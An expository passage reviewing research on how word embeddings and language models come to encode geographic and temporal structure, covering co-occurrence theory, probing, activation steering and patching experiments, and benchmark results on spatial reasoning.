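Earlier research had shown that Word2Vec, with long enough vectors, would make the product of any two words' vectors match their PMI. Real vectors have only a few hundred numbers, so they can only approximate the full table of PMI values. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation a slightly simplified Word2Vec learns. Its target is a close relative of PMI:

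M<sub>ij</sub> = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

For a pair that is twice as common as chance predicts, M is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. They diverge for stronger associations because M cannot exceed 2. M also cannot fall below −2, whereas the PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity, so such pairs would strongly influence a direct fit to PMI.

The simplified model learns the table's components, or eigenvectors. A component is a pattern with one number for each word, and multiplying it by the table changes only its scale. This change in scale, the component's eigenvalue, measures how much the pattern contributes to the table. The model learns the components one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue, until it has learned one for each dimension of its vectors. When Karkada, Simon and colleagues trained the model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, its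 vectors closely resembled those of the real Word2Vec, and each leading component corresponded to a recognisable topic.

### Four towns on a road

The theory's main assumption about places is translation symmetry:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

C can be almost any function of distance. Two pairs of towns that are equally far apart have the same PMI, wherever they are on the map. A town's fame doesn't matter, because P(i) and P(j) already account for how often each town is mentioned. Two villages 50 km apart have the same PMI as two capitals 50 km apart, although the capitals appear in text far more often.

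Take four towns spaced 100 km apart on a straight road, and suppose that their association halves with each step:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Researchers usually centre vectors before looking for components, which means subtracting the average vector so that only the differences between towns remain. The leading centred component is (2, 1, −1, −2). To check this, multiply each row of the table by the pattern and add up the products. Row A gives 2 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25, which is 2 again, and row B gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5, which is 1. Rows C and D give −1 and −2. The pattern comes back unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. There are two other centred components:

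| Component | A | B | C | D | Eigenvalue | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.00 | Half a wave |
| Second | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.56 | One wave |
| Third | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.38 | One and a half waves |

The leading component puts the towns in the right order but with the wrong spacing. The gaps between its values are 1, 2 and 1, although each town is 100 km from the next.

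A probe that uses only this component can rescale it but cannot correct the spacing. The towns are at 150, 50, −50 and −150 km from the middle of the road, and the best such probe puts them at 140, 70, −70 and −140 km, which still gives an R² of 0.98. The second component does not help because it has the same value for A and D. Adding the third, multiplied by 10 km, moves A out to 150 km and B in to 50 km, which makes the map exact. The table contained only associations that weaken with distance, not coordinates.

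### Waves across a larger map

The components of larger maps are also waves. If many towns are spaced evenly around a lake, multiplying a pattern by the table replaces each town's value with a weighted sum of all the towns' values. Because of translation symmetry, the weights depend only on how far apart the towns are. Multiplying a wave by the table therefore changes only its height and leaves its crests and troughs in the same places, so the components are sines and cosines.

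If association weakens steadily with distance, long waves have the largest eigenvalues. A town's closest associates have nearly the same value as the town itself in a long wave, so the sum is large, while in a short wave they are a mixture of crests and troughs that cancel out. For an association that falls exponentially, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues give the size of each component as

a = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²k²) )

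where σ is the distance over which the association falls to about 37% and k is larger for shorter waves. On a road with two ends the components are still sines and cosines, but whole waves no longer fit exactly between the ends. On a map they ripple in two dimensions, and the leading ones change slowly from one side to the other. Vectors of limited length keep the long waves and lose the short ones, which leaves a blurred map.

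A linear probe can read coordinates from these waves because it computes weighted sums. Longitude rises steadily from west to east, and adding up enough waves in the right proportions approximates a steady rise, as in a Fourier series. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the best probe that uses the r leading components:

ε² ≤ (6/π²) / ( (r/V)<sup>1/D</sup> − √D/2 )

Here ε² is the squared error as a share of the variance, so R² on the training places is 1 − ε². D is the number of dimensions, 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map, and V is 2 for a timeline and π for a map. On a map, R² is at least 0.88 with 100 components and at least 0.94 with 400. For large r, the limit on ε² shrinks in proportion to r<sup>−1/D</sup>, so halving it takes about twice as many components on a timeline and four times as many on a map.

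The proof covers an evenly spaced grid whose opposite edges join, so that moving off the right edge leads back to the left. The coordinates jump at this seam, and waves reproduce a jump badly. A map of a single country has no seam, so a probe may need fewer components, as with the four towns. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a small number of components puts places in roughly the right order. The published check of the formula used vectors for the years 1900 to 2020 instead of places, and the training error fell at about the predicted rate.

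### How well real text fits the assumption

In *Cities in interaction*, Peris (2021) counted how often web pages in Common Crawl name two Dutch places together. The counts were described rather well by a gravity model, in which joint mentions increase with the places' sizes and decrease with the distance between them. That is roughly what translation symmetry requires. The pattern was less regular in digitised newspapers, where the effect of distance weakened between 1869 and 1930. Many newspapers wrote more about places in their immediate area and the four largest cities of the western Netherlands, mostly at the expense of medium-sized cities that were closer than those four. PMI corrects for a city that is equally prominent everywhere, but not for one that is written about more in some regions than in others.

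Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues measured the relation directly for months and years. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are, and an exponential curve fits it very well, except for a month's association with itself. The curve also fits years after a constant shift, though the two world wars distort the pattern because so many articles discuss them. One of the theory's simplifying assumptions rules out negative eigenvalues, but about half of the components in this data have them. The published predictions still use this assumption because it is easier to apply than a weaker one that allows negative eigenvalues. The predictions match the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes.

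For geography they tested the consequences of the assumption rather than the assumption itself. They built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which association falls exponentially with the distance between the states' central points. States are not evenly spaced, so they calculated the components numerically. They then compared these with the components of three kinds of real vectors:

- static vectors computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia
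- vectors from EmbeddingGemma, an embedding model with 308 million parameters
- activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B, at the end of the prompt "The location of the US state" followed by the state's name.

The leading components of all three vary gradually across the United States, much like those of the artificial table. Static vectors with fewer dimensions matched the table better than those with more.

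The evidence is weaker for geography than for months and years. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues chose the strength and range of the association by eye, although they found that the patterns hardly depend on either. They give no measure of how closely the maps agree, and they left out Gemma's strongest component, which tracks token counts. The tables of similarities between states also contain other information, though geography is the main pattern.

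Shared membership in a region could produce similar maps. Suppose that towns A and B are in one region and C and D in another, with an association of 0.5 within a region and 0.1 between regions. The leading component is then (1, 1, −1, −1). It also separates one end of the road from the other, and a probe that uses it alone predicts position along the road with an R² of 0.8, although A and B now have the same value. If text associates states mainly because they belong to the South or to New England, the leading components would still vary slowly across the country.

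A researcher could separate the two cases by plotting association against distance, with one curve for pairs of towns in the same region and another for pairs on either side of a border. If the curves coincided, distance would be enough to explain the associations. If association dropped sharply at the border, the components would contain steps. On a world map, strong associations between distant places, such as Australia and Britain, also violate the assumption that association falls with distance.

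### Why the map survives missing sentences

If the vectors got their geometry directly from sentences that name two places, deleting those sentences should destroy it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues tried this with months. They set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and computed new vectors with 1,000 numbers each for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors came close to the associations that had been deleted. (The researchers left May out when they looked for the circle, because it is also a verb.)

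The information that places the months in a circle came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Adding ten seasonal words to a table of only the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. As the researchers added more words, the error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number added, and it was lower with seasonal words than with random ones.

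They explain this with a latent variable, something that influences the words of a text without necessarily appearing in it. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a season t<sub>i</sub> in which it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t<sub>i</sub>))

The function g is positive near the word's season and negative far from it. If words occur independently once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

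P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) (1 + K(t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>j</sub>))

where K depends only on the difference between the two seasons. Translation symmetry then no longer needs to be assumed.

The same calculation works for places. Suppose that half of all texts about a country concern the north and half the south. The name of a northern town and the word "snow" are each 50% more common than average in texts about the north and 50% less common in texts about the south. They occur together (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2, or 1.25, times as often as they would by chance. The pattern is reversed for the name of a southern town, so it occurs with "snow" only (1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) / 2, or 0.75, times as often as it would by chance. Two northern towns therefore have similar associations with "snow", even if no sentence names both.

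Because thousands of words vary with the season, the seasonal components have very large eigenvalues. The associations between months fill only 144 of the 625 million cells in the table, so deleting them hardly changes those components. The limited length of the vectors is essential because it restricts them to patterns that many words share. Vectors as long as the vocabulary could also reproduce the deleted cells.

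Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues suggest that the argument also applies to geography, but did not repeat the experiment with cities. Avery and colleagues had controlled which words occurred together and concluded that maps from text do need direct co-occurrence. To test whether that conclusion holds when thousands of other words vary with location, researchers could delete every passage that names two cities from a large corpus, train new vectors on the rest, and train a probe on those vectors. GloVe vectors kept most of their geographic accuracy after Barenholtz removed the directions for country names, which offers some indirect support for the latent-variable account.

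A latent variable can also be a yes-or-no attribute. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by a list of such attributes, such as whether it is feminine or royal. If each attribute independently affects which words appear near a given word, that word's vector is the sum of one direction per attribute, plus a constant. This explains why "king" − "man" + "woman" comes close to "queen", and why it still does after researchers remove all passages in which the paired words occur together.

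For places, the attributes could be "in Europe", "in Italy" and "on the coast". The vectors would then contain a list of memberships, as in the country-only reading, and a probe could still draw a map from them. So word counts can produce a geometry with either gradual positions or a list of countries. When Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues combined a continuous variable with yes-or-no attributes in one model, the variable and the attributes each had their own components. Real vectors could therefore contain both.

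### Correlated words and cities on a compass

Models other than Word2Vec arrange correlated words in similar ways. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then restore a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The compressed list has fewer numbers than there are words, so the words' directions have to overlap (superposition). Researchers had mostly treated the overlap as noise that the network must filter out.

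Overlap between the directions of different words can help when the words are correlated. If the input contains only "Christmas", the network restores it with a strength of about 0.2 instead of 1. When "December" is also present, its direction overlaps with that of "Christmas" and strengthens it. The other words improved the result for 81% of the test passages containing "Christmas". Because this overlap helps, the network gives similar directions to words that occur together, and the months form a circle. When more numbers are available, the network gives each month its own direction and the circle disappears. A tightly compressed model should therefore be more likely to arrange places like a map than a model with spare capacity.

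A network can position a word correctly even when it represents the word itself poorly. Words that the network could hardly restore, with an R² below 0.3, still lay among words with related meanings. Similarly, a model might place a little-known Norwegian village near other Norwegian villages because texts about them share general vocabulary, even if the model contains almost no information specific to that village.

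Prieto and colleagues also produced a map without any text. They took the 1,000 most populous US cities from GeoNames and trained a network to predict in which of eight compass directions one city lies from another. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the input. A linear probe trained on some of the cities' vectors predicted the locations of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network also depended on these coordinates. Its accuracy was 98% with the full vectors, 93% when the researchers kept only the vector directions that the probe had found, and 22% when they removed those directions.

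This experiment shows that a map can arise from something other than word co-occurrence. It can't show that text contains a map, because the training answers came from the cities' true locations. In the compression networks, the arrangement of words follows from which words occur together. The compass network instead has what Prieto and colleagues call a value-coding feature, a number such as longitude that the network represents because it uses that number in a calculation. They consider it an open problem to tell these two cases apart in a large language model.

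### Where the geometry comes from and what it is

The theory supports Barenholtz's caution about probes. If associations weaken with distance, even a method that only compresses a table of counts will produce vectors from which a probe can read coordinates.

The theory does not limit what a language model can learn. Its proofs apply to word vectors, and the evidence that they carry over to Gemma is a visual comparison of maps. Unlike static vectors, language models also use context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, its representation in Gemma moves towards the circle of months over successive layers. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs first and more complex patterns later, so a map based on counts may be only a starting point. Later learning could explain the part of Llama-2's order within countries that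 GloVe vectors cannot predict.

A geometry learned from counts can still represent space, just as a map drawn from a table of travel times is still a map. In the latent-variable account, places are associated with certain words because texts are about particular locations, and the vectors recover those locations from their effects on words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues lean towards this view when they describe similar structures, such as a colour wheel learned from text, as "a form of perceptual grounding".

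This defence holds only if the vectors' components change gradually within countries, since components that change only at borders identify just the country a place is in. A stricter definition of representation would also require the model to use the geometry, as the compass network does when it compares two cities.

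## Changing the internal representation to see whether answers change

When Prieto and colleagues removed the coordinates that their probe had found in the compass network, the network's accuracy collapsed, so it must have depended on them. Finding coordinates with a probe doesn't by itself show that a network uses them.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why with an example from earlier philosophy. Neurons vary slightly in colour, and their shades might by chance match some pattern in the outside world. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the shades don't represent the pattern. Williams argues that such a match counts as representation only if later processing responds to it and success at some task depends on how close the match is.

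Changing the activations without changing the prompt can test both conditions. If the model uses an internal location, its answers should improve when that location is made more accurate and get worse when it is made less accurate. Williams points out that even if the answers change this way, the model might depend only on a match between its activations and the statistics of text, which also resemble geography.

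### Moving a city's activations towards a chosen location

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues tried this on two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They took cities from 100 countries, added the district to each name ("London, Ontario"), and averaged the activations over prompts that asked for latitude and longitude.

They first checked whether a model's activations rank countries by distance in the same order as the globe does. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.2, so about 60% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Probes gave clearer results, which improved up to about layer 12. Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, unlike in Llama-2. Some probes minimised distance over the globe instead of squared error in degrees.

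To change a city's location, Chen and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations h in small steps:

h<sub>new</sub> = h − ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's error, and ∂L/∂h is the rate at which the error changes with each activation. In the toy example with four European cities, Rome had activations of 0.5 and 1.0, and the probe put it at 46° N, 13.5° E. Repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the gradient would eventually change the activations to −0.2 and 0.9, for which the probe gives the correct 42° N, 12° E. Adding the gradient moves the probe's estimate away from Rome's true location. Subtracting the gradient with another city's coordinates in L moves the estimate towards that city.

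The first test used a separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The classifier became more accurate when the edits made the city's location in GPT-Neo's earlier activations more accurate, and less accurate when they made the location less accurate. Adding random noise made no difference, but Chen and colleagues don't report how large the noise was. When they moved Tokyo's encoded location towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

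This test gives little evidence about whether GPT-Neo itself uses the location. The residual stream carries an edit forward to the last layer even if no layer in between responds to it, so the classifier may just be detecting the edit there.

The Tokyo result also doesn't require a map. A probe that only adds up country features, the possibility that Gurnee and Tegmark raised, would produce it too. In a model with just four such features, moving Tokyo to the longitude of Buenos Aires (58° W) with the smallest possible change has this effect:

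| Country | Longitude, and probe weight | Feature before | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 138 | 1 | 0.36 |
| South Korea | 128 | 0 | −0.59 |
| Brazil | −53 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Argentina | −64 | 0 | 0.30 |

This model contains only a list of countries, yet its South American features rise, its Asian ones fall and Japan remains the highest, as in the experiment.

### The effect on the next word

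The second test measured GPT-Neo's own output. The prompt gave a city and its district, followed by "is located in the country of", and the correct answer was the first token of the country's name. Chen and colleagues edited the layer 12 activations at the last token of the city's name in 80 steps, then let the remaining layers run as usual. The score in the last row is the logit, the model's raw score for a token before it converts scores to probabilities.

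| Measure | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | up by 0.0018 | down to nearly zero |
| Correct token among the top five | up by 0.0035 | down to nearly zero |
| Score of the correct token | up by 0.0118 | down by 9.25 |

The improvement is statistically significant, but it amounts to about two more correct answers per thousand cities. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. The prompt also included the district, so a better location may have added little information.

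The collapse in the other column is large but hard to interpret. Edits towards the true location stop when the probe's error reaches zero, but edits away from it can continue indefinitely. With squared error, the steps also get larger as the error grows. If each step increased the error by 10%, 80 steps would turn an error of 100 km into one of about 200,000 km, five times the Earth's circumference. Activations that far from normal could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent.

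For the next-word test, Chen and colleagues report no results for random changes of the same size, which would have been the obvious control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which edits the direction that determines which language a model writes in, includes such a control by scaling random directions to the length of the real edit. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any chosen one, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

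Random directions can be too weak a comparison, though. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that a model's output is sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, which changes with the context, so most random edits largely miss them. An edit of the same size along a direction for some other property of cities, such as population, would be a stricter comparison.

### Activation patching

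Activation patching replaces activations from one prompt with ones the model computed for another. In the usual terminology, the "clean" prompt supplies the activations and the "corrupted" prompt receives them. For example, the clean prompt could be "Turin is in the country of" and the corrupted prompt could be "Lyon is in the country of".

1. Run the clean prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the probability of each possible next token. "France" should be the most likely.
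3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one token and layer, replace the activations with those saved from the clean prompt.
4. Compare the new probabilities with the earlier ones. If "Italy" has become much more likely, the activations at that point affect the answer.

Repeating the last two steps for every token and layer shows where in the model the relevant information is. The replacement values are realistic, since the model produced them. But they carry over everything about Turin, including its language, industries and country, so a changed answer doesn't show that geographic position was responsible.

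De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, used the method to study how Gemma 2 2B processes the word "near". They wrote clean prompts for 249 places in the United Kingdom with more than 50,000 people, such as "In the United Kingdom, Loughborough is a place located near the city of". The corrupted prompts replaced "near" with one of 20 distances of up to a thousand miles, such as "five miles from" or "two hundred miles from".

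At each position they replaced the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at once, then slid this window through the model. In preliminary tests, MLP outputs had seemed the most sensitive place to patch.

Neither kind of prompt has a single right answer, so they compared all the next-token probabilities using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is a token's probability after the clean prompt and q its probability in another run, one version is

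KL = Σ p log(p / q)

The effect of patching is how much it reduces the divergence between the model's output and the clean output, starting from the corrupted output. Suppose only two answers are possible. The clean prompt gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the corrupted prompt 20% and 80%, and the patched run 50% and 50%. The divergence falls from 0.38 to 0.02, so the effect is 0.36. An effect of zero means patching made no difference, and a negative effect means it moved the output farther from the clean one.

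The effect was strongest in the first layers, at the number's last token, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". It was weaker and more spread out at "miles" and "from". De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that patching the number disrupts its processing and shifts the output towards "near". The effect was larger for longer distances, especially hundreds of miles, but smaller for "a hundred" and "a thousand". Gemma's answers for these two round numbers were already closer to its answers for "near", perhaps because it treats such expressions less literally.

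These comparisons between distances need some care, because a patch that fully restores the clean output has an effect equal to the original divergence. Dividing each effect by the original divergence would show whether patching works better for longer distances or just has more to correct.

The prompts also differ in token count, since "near" is one token and every distance has at least two. If the tokens correspond from left to right, "two" receives the activations of "near", and "hundred" receives those of "the". The strongest effect would then come from deleting part of a number, not from inserting the idea of nearness. De Sabbata and colleagues point out this mismatch. They tried padding the prompts and using longer phrases such as "geographically near", but saw no clear advantage. They call the results preliminary and ask for tests with more places and prompts.

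The experiment shows that Gemma's output depends on the stated distance. It can't show that the model compares this distance with the positions of real cities, because the measured effect includes any change in the probabilities, whether or not the cities that get higher probabilities are at the right distance.

### Replacing a fact about where a place is

Interventions have given clearer results for facts about which region contains a place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The sentence doesn't name Texas, but the model activates features for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. Replacing these features changes the answer.

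This is good evidence that the model uses geographic knowledge. It combines the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. But neither fact involves a position, so a model that stored states as a plain list could take the same two steps. The result supports the interpretation that a model represents which region a place is in, but it doesn't show whether the model also uses coordinates.

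Williams discusses a similar experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in which adding a vector changed the model's answer from a country to its capital. The vector came from the pair Poland and Warsaw, but it also worked for many other countries, such as China and Somalia. It had no effect in 37% of cases. The model's processing in this experiment depends on a relation between vectors, as Williams requires, but the relation is "capital of" rather than "north of".

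Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested facts and coordinates side by side in Llama-2-7B. Their method exchanges only part of the activations at the last token of a city's name. For example, it might insert the part of Tokyo's activations that encodes the continent into a prompt about Paris. The model should then answer that Paris is in Asia but still say that people there speak French. Training searches for a set of directions that changes the intended answer and leaves the others alone. The table gives the best method's success rates on cities that it had not been trained on:

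| Property | Intended answer changed | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 66% | 83% |
| Time zone | 62% | 93% |
| Language | 52% | 86% |
| Latitude | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 46% | 93% |

Nearly half of the exchanges changed the stated latitude or longitude to that of the other city, so the activations at the city's name affect these answers. But latitude and longitude were among the hardest properties to separate, and changing one tended to change the other. This is more likely if the exchanged part mostly identified the city, which determines both, than if the model stored them as two independent coordinates.

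The exchanged part of the representation was also large. Huang and colleagues got better results for most properties when they exchanged 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 directions than when they exchanged fewer. The answers are also numbers rather than locations. For example, one prompt gives Rio de Janeiro's latitude as 23, without the minus sign that marks southern latitudes.

### Editing latitude and longitude directions

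In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) moved activations in Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models along a single direction by many different amounts. This can test positions between two real cities, which exchanging the cities' activations can't do. They found the directions with partial least squares regression, which looks for a few directions along which activations vary closely with a given number. This number was the model's own answer to questions like "What is the longitude of Tegernsee?", so errors in the model's knowledge did not count against the fit.

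In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the regression predicted the stated latitude with an R² of 0.82 and the stated longitude with an R² of 0.79. Two or three directions gave most of this accuracy. For each property, Heinzerling and Inui then edited the activations of 100 other entities in five layers at once and recorded how the answers changed. For a person's year of birth, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the stated number was 0.84. For longitude it was 0.55, so larger edits tended to give larger numbers, but not reliably.

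Edits meant for one property also changed the answers about others, with an average correlation of 0.58 in the same model. The effect of a longitude edit on longitude was therefore no stronger than a typical side effect. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some of the directions represent small and large numbers in general, although real correlations between properties, such as latitude and population, complicate the comparison. An edit along a direction for large numbers could raise a town's stated longitude without changing how the model represents its location. The experiment doesn't compare the edits with edits along random directions of the same length.

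El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, compared targeted edits with random ones in Llama 3 8B, using questions like "Is Cairo's latitude higher than Jerusalem's?" They shifted the model's representation of the second place along the strongest latitude direction and counted how often the answer switched between yes and no. For years of birth and death, equivalent edits switched clearly more answers than shifts along random directions did. The gap was much smaller for latitude, and they acknowledge that the direction may not matter for this property.

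The model's poor performance could explain the weak result. It could state most of the latitudes, but even with the best of ten prompts it compared them correctly only 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The measure also counts every switch, including those in the wrong direction. Moving Jerusalem north should only change the answer to the question about Cairo from "yes" to "no".

No one appears to have published an experiment that edits latitude or longitude directions in a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Later tests based on RAVEL, such as *MIB* (2025) and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), change a city's continent, country or language but not its coordinates. *SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to evaluate sparse autoencoders, with the example of changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

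### Shifting a place by a set distance

A decisive test would shift a place's internal position by a known amount and then ask several kinds of question about it. Suppose a researcher moves Orléans four degrees south, about 445 km, to a point near Albi. If the model works out its answers from positions, they should change like this:

| City | Distance from Orléans, before | After | Direction from Orléans, before | After |
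|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 110 km | 550 km | North | North |
| Lyon | 330 km | 310 km | South-east | North-east |
| Toulouse | 480 km | 50 km | South | South-west |

Lyon is the most useful of the three, because its distance hardly changes while its direction changes from south-east to north-east. A general disturbance is unlikely to produce that combination. The answers for the nearest large towns should change too, from places like Blois to places like Albi. Answers about the town's population or history should stay the same.

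To find the right edit, the researcher could train a probe only on other French towns, which would keep differences between countries out of the directions it learns. The edit must also change latitude without changing longitude. With the toy probe, adding 0.48 to the first activation and subtracting 0.06 from the second moves a city's predicted position three degrees north and leaves its longitude unchanged. Moving the activations along the latitude weights alone would also shift the predicted position west.

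The directions a probe finds may still be the wrong ones to edit. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* reports that linear probes often find directions with little effect on the model's output. Restricting the probes to directions that do affect the output improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced the probes' accuracy by only 3%.

Straight-line edits can also cause problems. In the experiments of *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), they led to unnatural answers, while edits that followed the curve formed by real activations produced smooth sequences of natural ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) builds such a path for properties like temperature and colour by averaging activations within narrow ranges of values and moving from one average to the next. For latitude,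 a researcher could average the activations for French towns in half-degree bands and move the activation for Orléans from one band's average to the next.

The edit should be at the town's name rather than at the end of the prompt, so that later layers still have to turn the new position into an answer. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* describes edits to the relative positions of objects, made at the final token just before the model answered. These edits produced "above" and "below" in all 100 attempts for each word, but "behind" in only 5 of 100. An edit at the final token might make the word "above" more likely without changing the object's position in the model's representation.

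Several kinds of question are necessary because a model may not use the same map for all of them. On spatial reasoning tasks, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* finds that features for relations, orientation and coordinates overlap little. The model should also answer the questions well without any edit, which rules out the latitude comparisons on which Llama 3 8B did barely better than guessing.

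Different readings predict different results as the shift increases from half a degree to four:

- If the model uses positions, the distances should change steadily, and the answers should all point to the same new location. A researcher could check this by working out where Orléans would have to be to fit the stated distances.
- If the model uses only regions, the answers should stay the same for a while and then jump to those for a typical southern town.
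- If the direction stands for large and small numbers, the stated latitude should fall, but Albi should come no closer.

If shifting the coordinates doesn't change the answers, the edit may have missed the part of the activations that the model uses to answer, or the model may be repeating memorised facts about Orléans. Replacing all the activations for Orléans with those for Albi would help to distinguish these explanations. If the answers then change, the model is using something about Albi other than the coordinates that the probe reads.

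## From locating places to reasoning about them

Gurnee and Tegmark drew a recognisable world map from Llama-2's activations, but the model had trouble with basic questions about the relative positions of places. A model can therefore contain information about locations without being able to calculate with it. Several studies test whether models can do such calculations, and a few also examine the models' internals.

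### Seventeen tasks with names and coordinates

Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested 14 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Mistral AI, all from 2025 or earlier. Their 57,800 questions use 18,196 places from GeoNames. Nine of the 17 tasks are calculations with coordinates that the prompt supplies, such as the distance between two points. The other eight require knowledge of the world, such as which city is at a given point. The models had no search or mapping tools. Truong and colleagues turned their built-in reasoning off or down, but the prompt allowed them to write out their working. The table gives the lowest and highest scores on some of the tasks:

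| Task | Locations given as | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between four cities with the same name | Coordinates | 98% | 100% |
| Distance between two points | Coordinates | 68% | 99.9% |
| Bearing (angle from north) from one point to another | Coordinates | 45% | 99.9% |
| Odd one out among five cities | Names | 4% | 95% |
| Compass direction between two cities | Names | 35% | 87% |
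| Compass direction between two points | Coordinates | 32% | 71% |
| Point part of the way along a route | Coordinates | 0.1% | 71% |
| Area of a polygon | Coordinates | 0% | 54% |
| City at a point | Coordinates | 1% | 23% |

The prompt gives the coordinates of both places, so a high score for distance shows only that the model can apply a formula, not that it has an internal map.

The models averaged 67.7% on the knowledge tasks and 57.8% on the calculations. Truong and colleagues conclude that the models are generally more reliable at geography than at geometry, but six of the eight knowledge tasks only require picking from a few options, so guessing earns some points, while a guess at a polygon's area will almost never be within 5%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the calculations. Extra training on the benchmark's tasks raised Qwen3-30B's calculation score by 4.3 points and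 lowered its knowledge score by 1.6, so the two abilities can change separately.

### Directions from names alone

In one task that comes close to testing an internal map, the model gets the names of two cities on the same continent, 200 to 3,000 km apart, and must say whether the second is north, south, east or west of the first. It has to supply both locations itself. All 14 models beat the 25% expected from guessing, but on average they did about equally well when the prompt gave coordinates for two points. GPT-5-mini calculated 99.8% of bearings correctly, yet it chose the right compass direction between points with known coordinates only 46.6% of the time.

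The answer key may account for some of the lost points. In one published example, the expected direction from a point in western Kenya to one near Coimbra, Portugal, is west. But the benchmark's own formula gives a bearing of 321 degrees, which is north-west and slightly closer to north than to west. North-west is not among the options, so even a model with a perfect map could lose points.

Truong and colleagues also used an older set of questions designed to mislead anyone who judges a city's position by its country. Toronto, for example, is south of Portland, Oregon, although Canada as a whole is north of the United States. GPT-4.1 answered seven of ten such questions correctly from the names alone and all ten when the prompt included coordinates. A model that represented only each city's country should get these questions wrong, so the seven correct answers suggest more precise knowledge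 of where the cities are. However, ten questions is a small sample, and people often write about surprising facts like these, so the model may have seen some of the answers in its training data.

### Naming a larger city nearby

Given a point's coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59.4%, 26.4% and 1.0%. When the models got the city wrong, they typically named a larger one nearby. For a point in Emure-Ekiti, a town in south-western Nigeria, GPT-4.1 answered Akure, which is about 35 km away and the capital of a neighbouring state.

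State capitals appear in text more often than small towns, which could explain this error. The regional scores fit that explanation. Models named the right city for 14.7% of points in North America but only 2.6% in South Asia, while their accuracy in calculating distances varied much less between regions.

This task is the reverse of probing, because the model starts from numeric coordinates and has to produce the town's name. A model could fail at this and still locate the town well when given its name.

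Truong and colleagues argue that the models have not simply memorised pairs of coordinates and places, because random shifts of up to about a kilometre hardly affected accuracy. But such shifts would also hardly affect a model that had memorised coordinates to the nearest tenth of a degree, about 11 km. Another of their tests addresses this possibility by giving a place's name and latitude and asking for the longitude to within a tenth of a degree. The models were right only 8.3% of the time on average.

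### Maps drawn from answers

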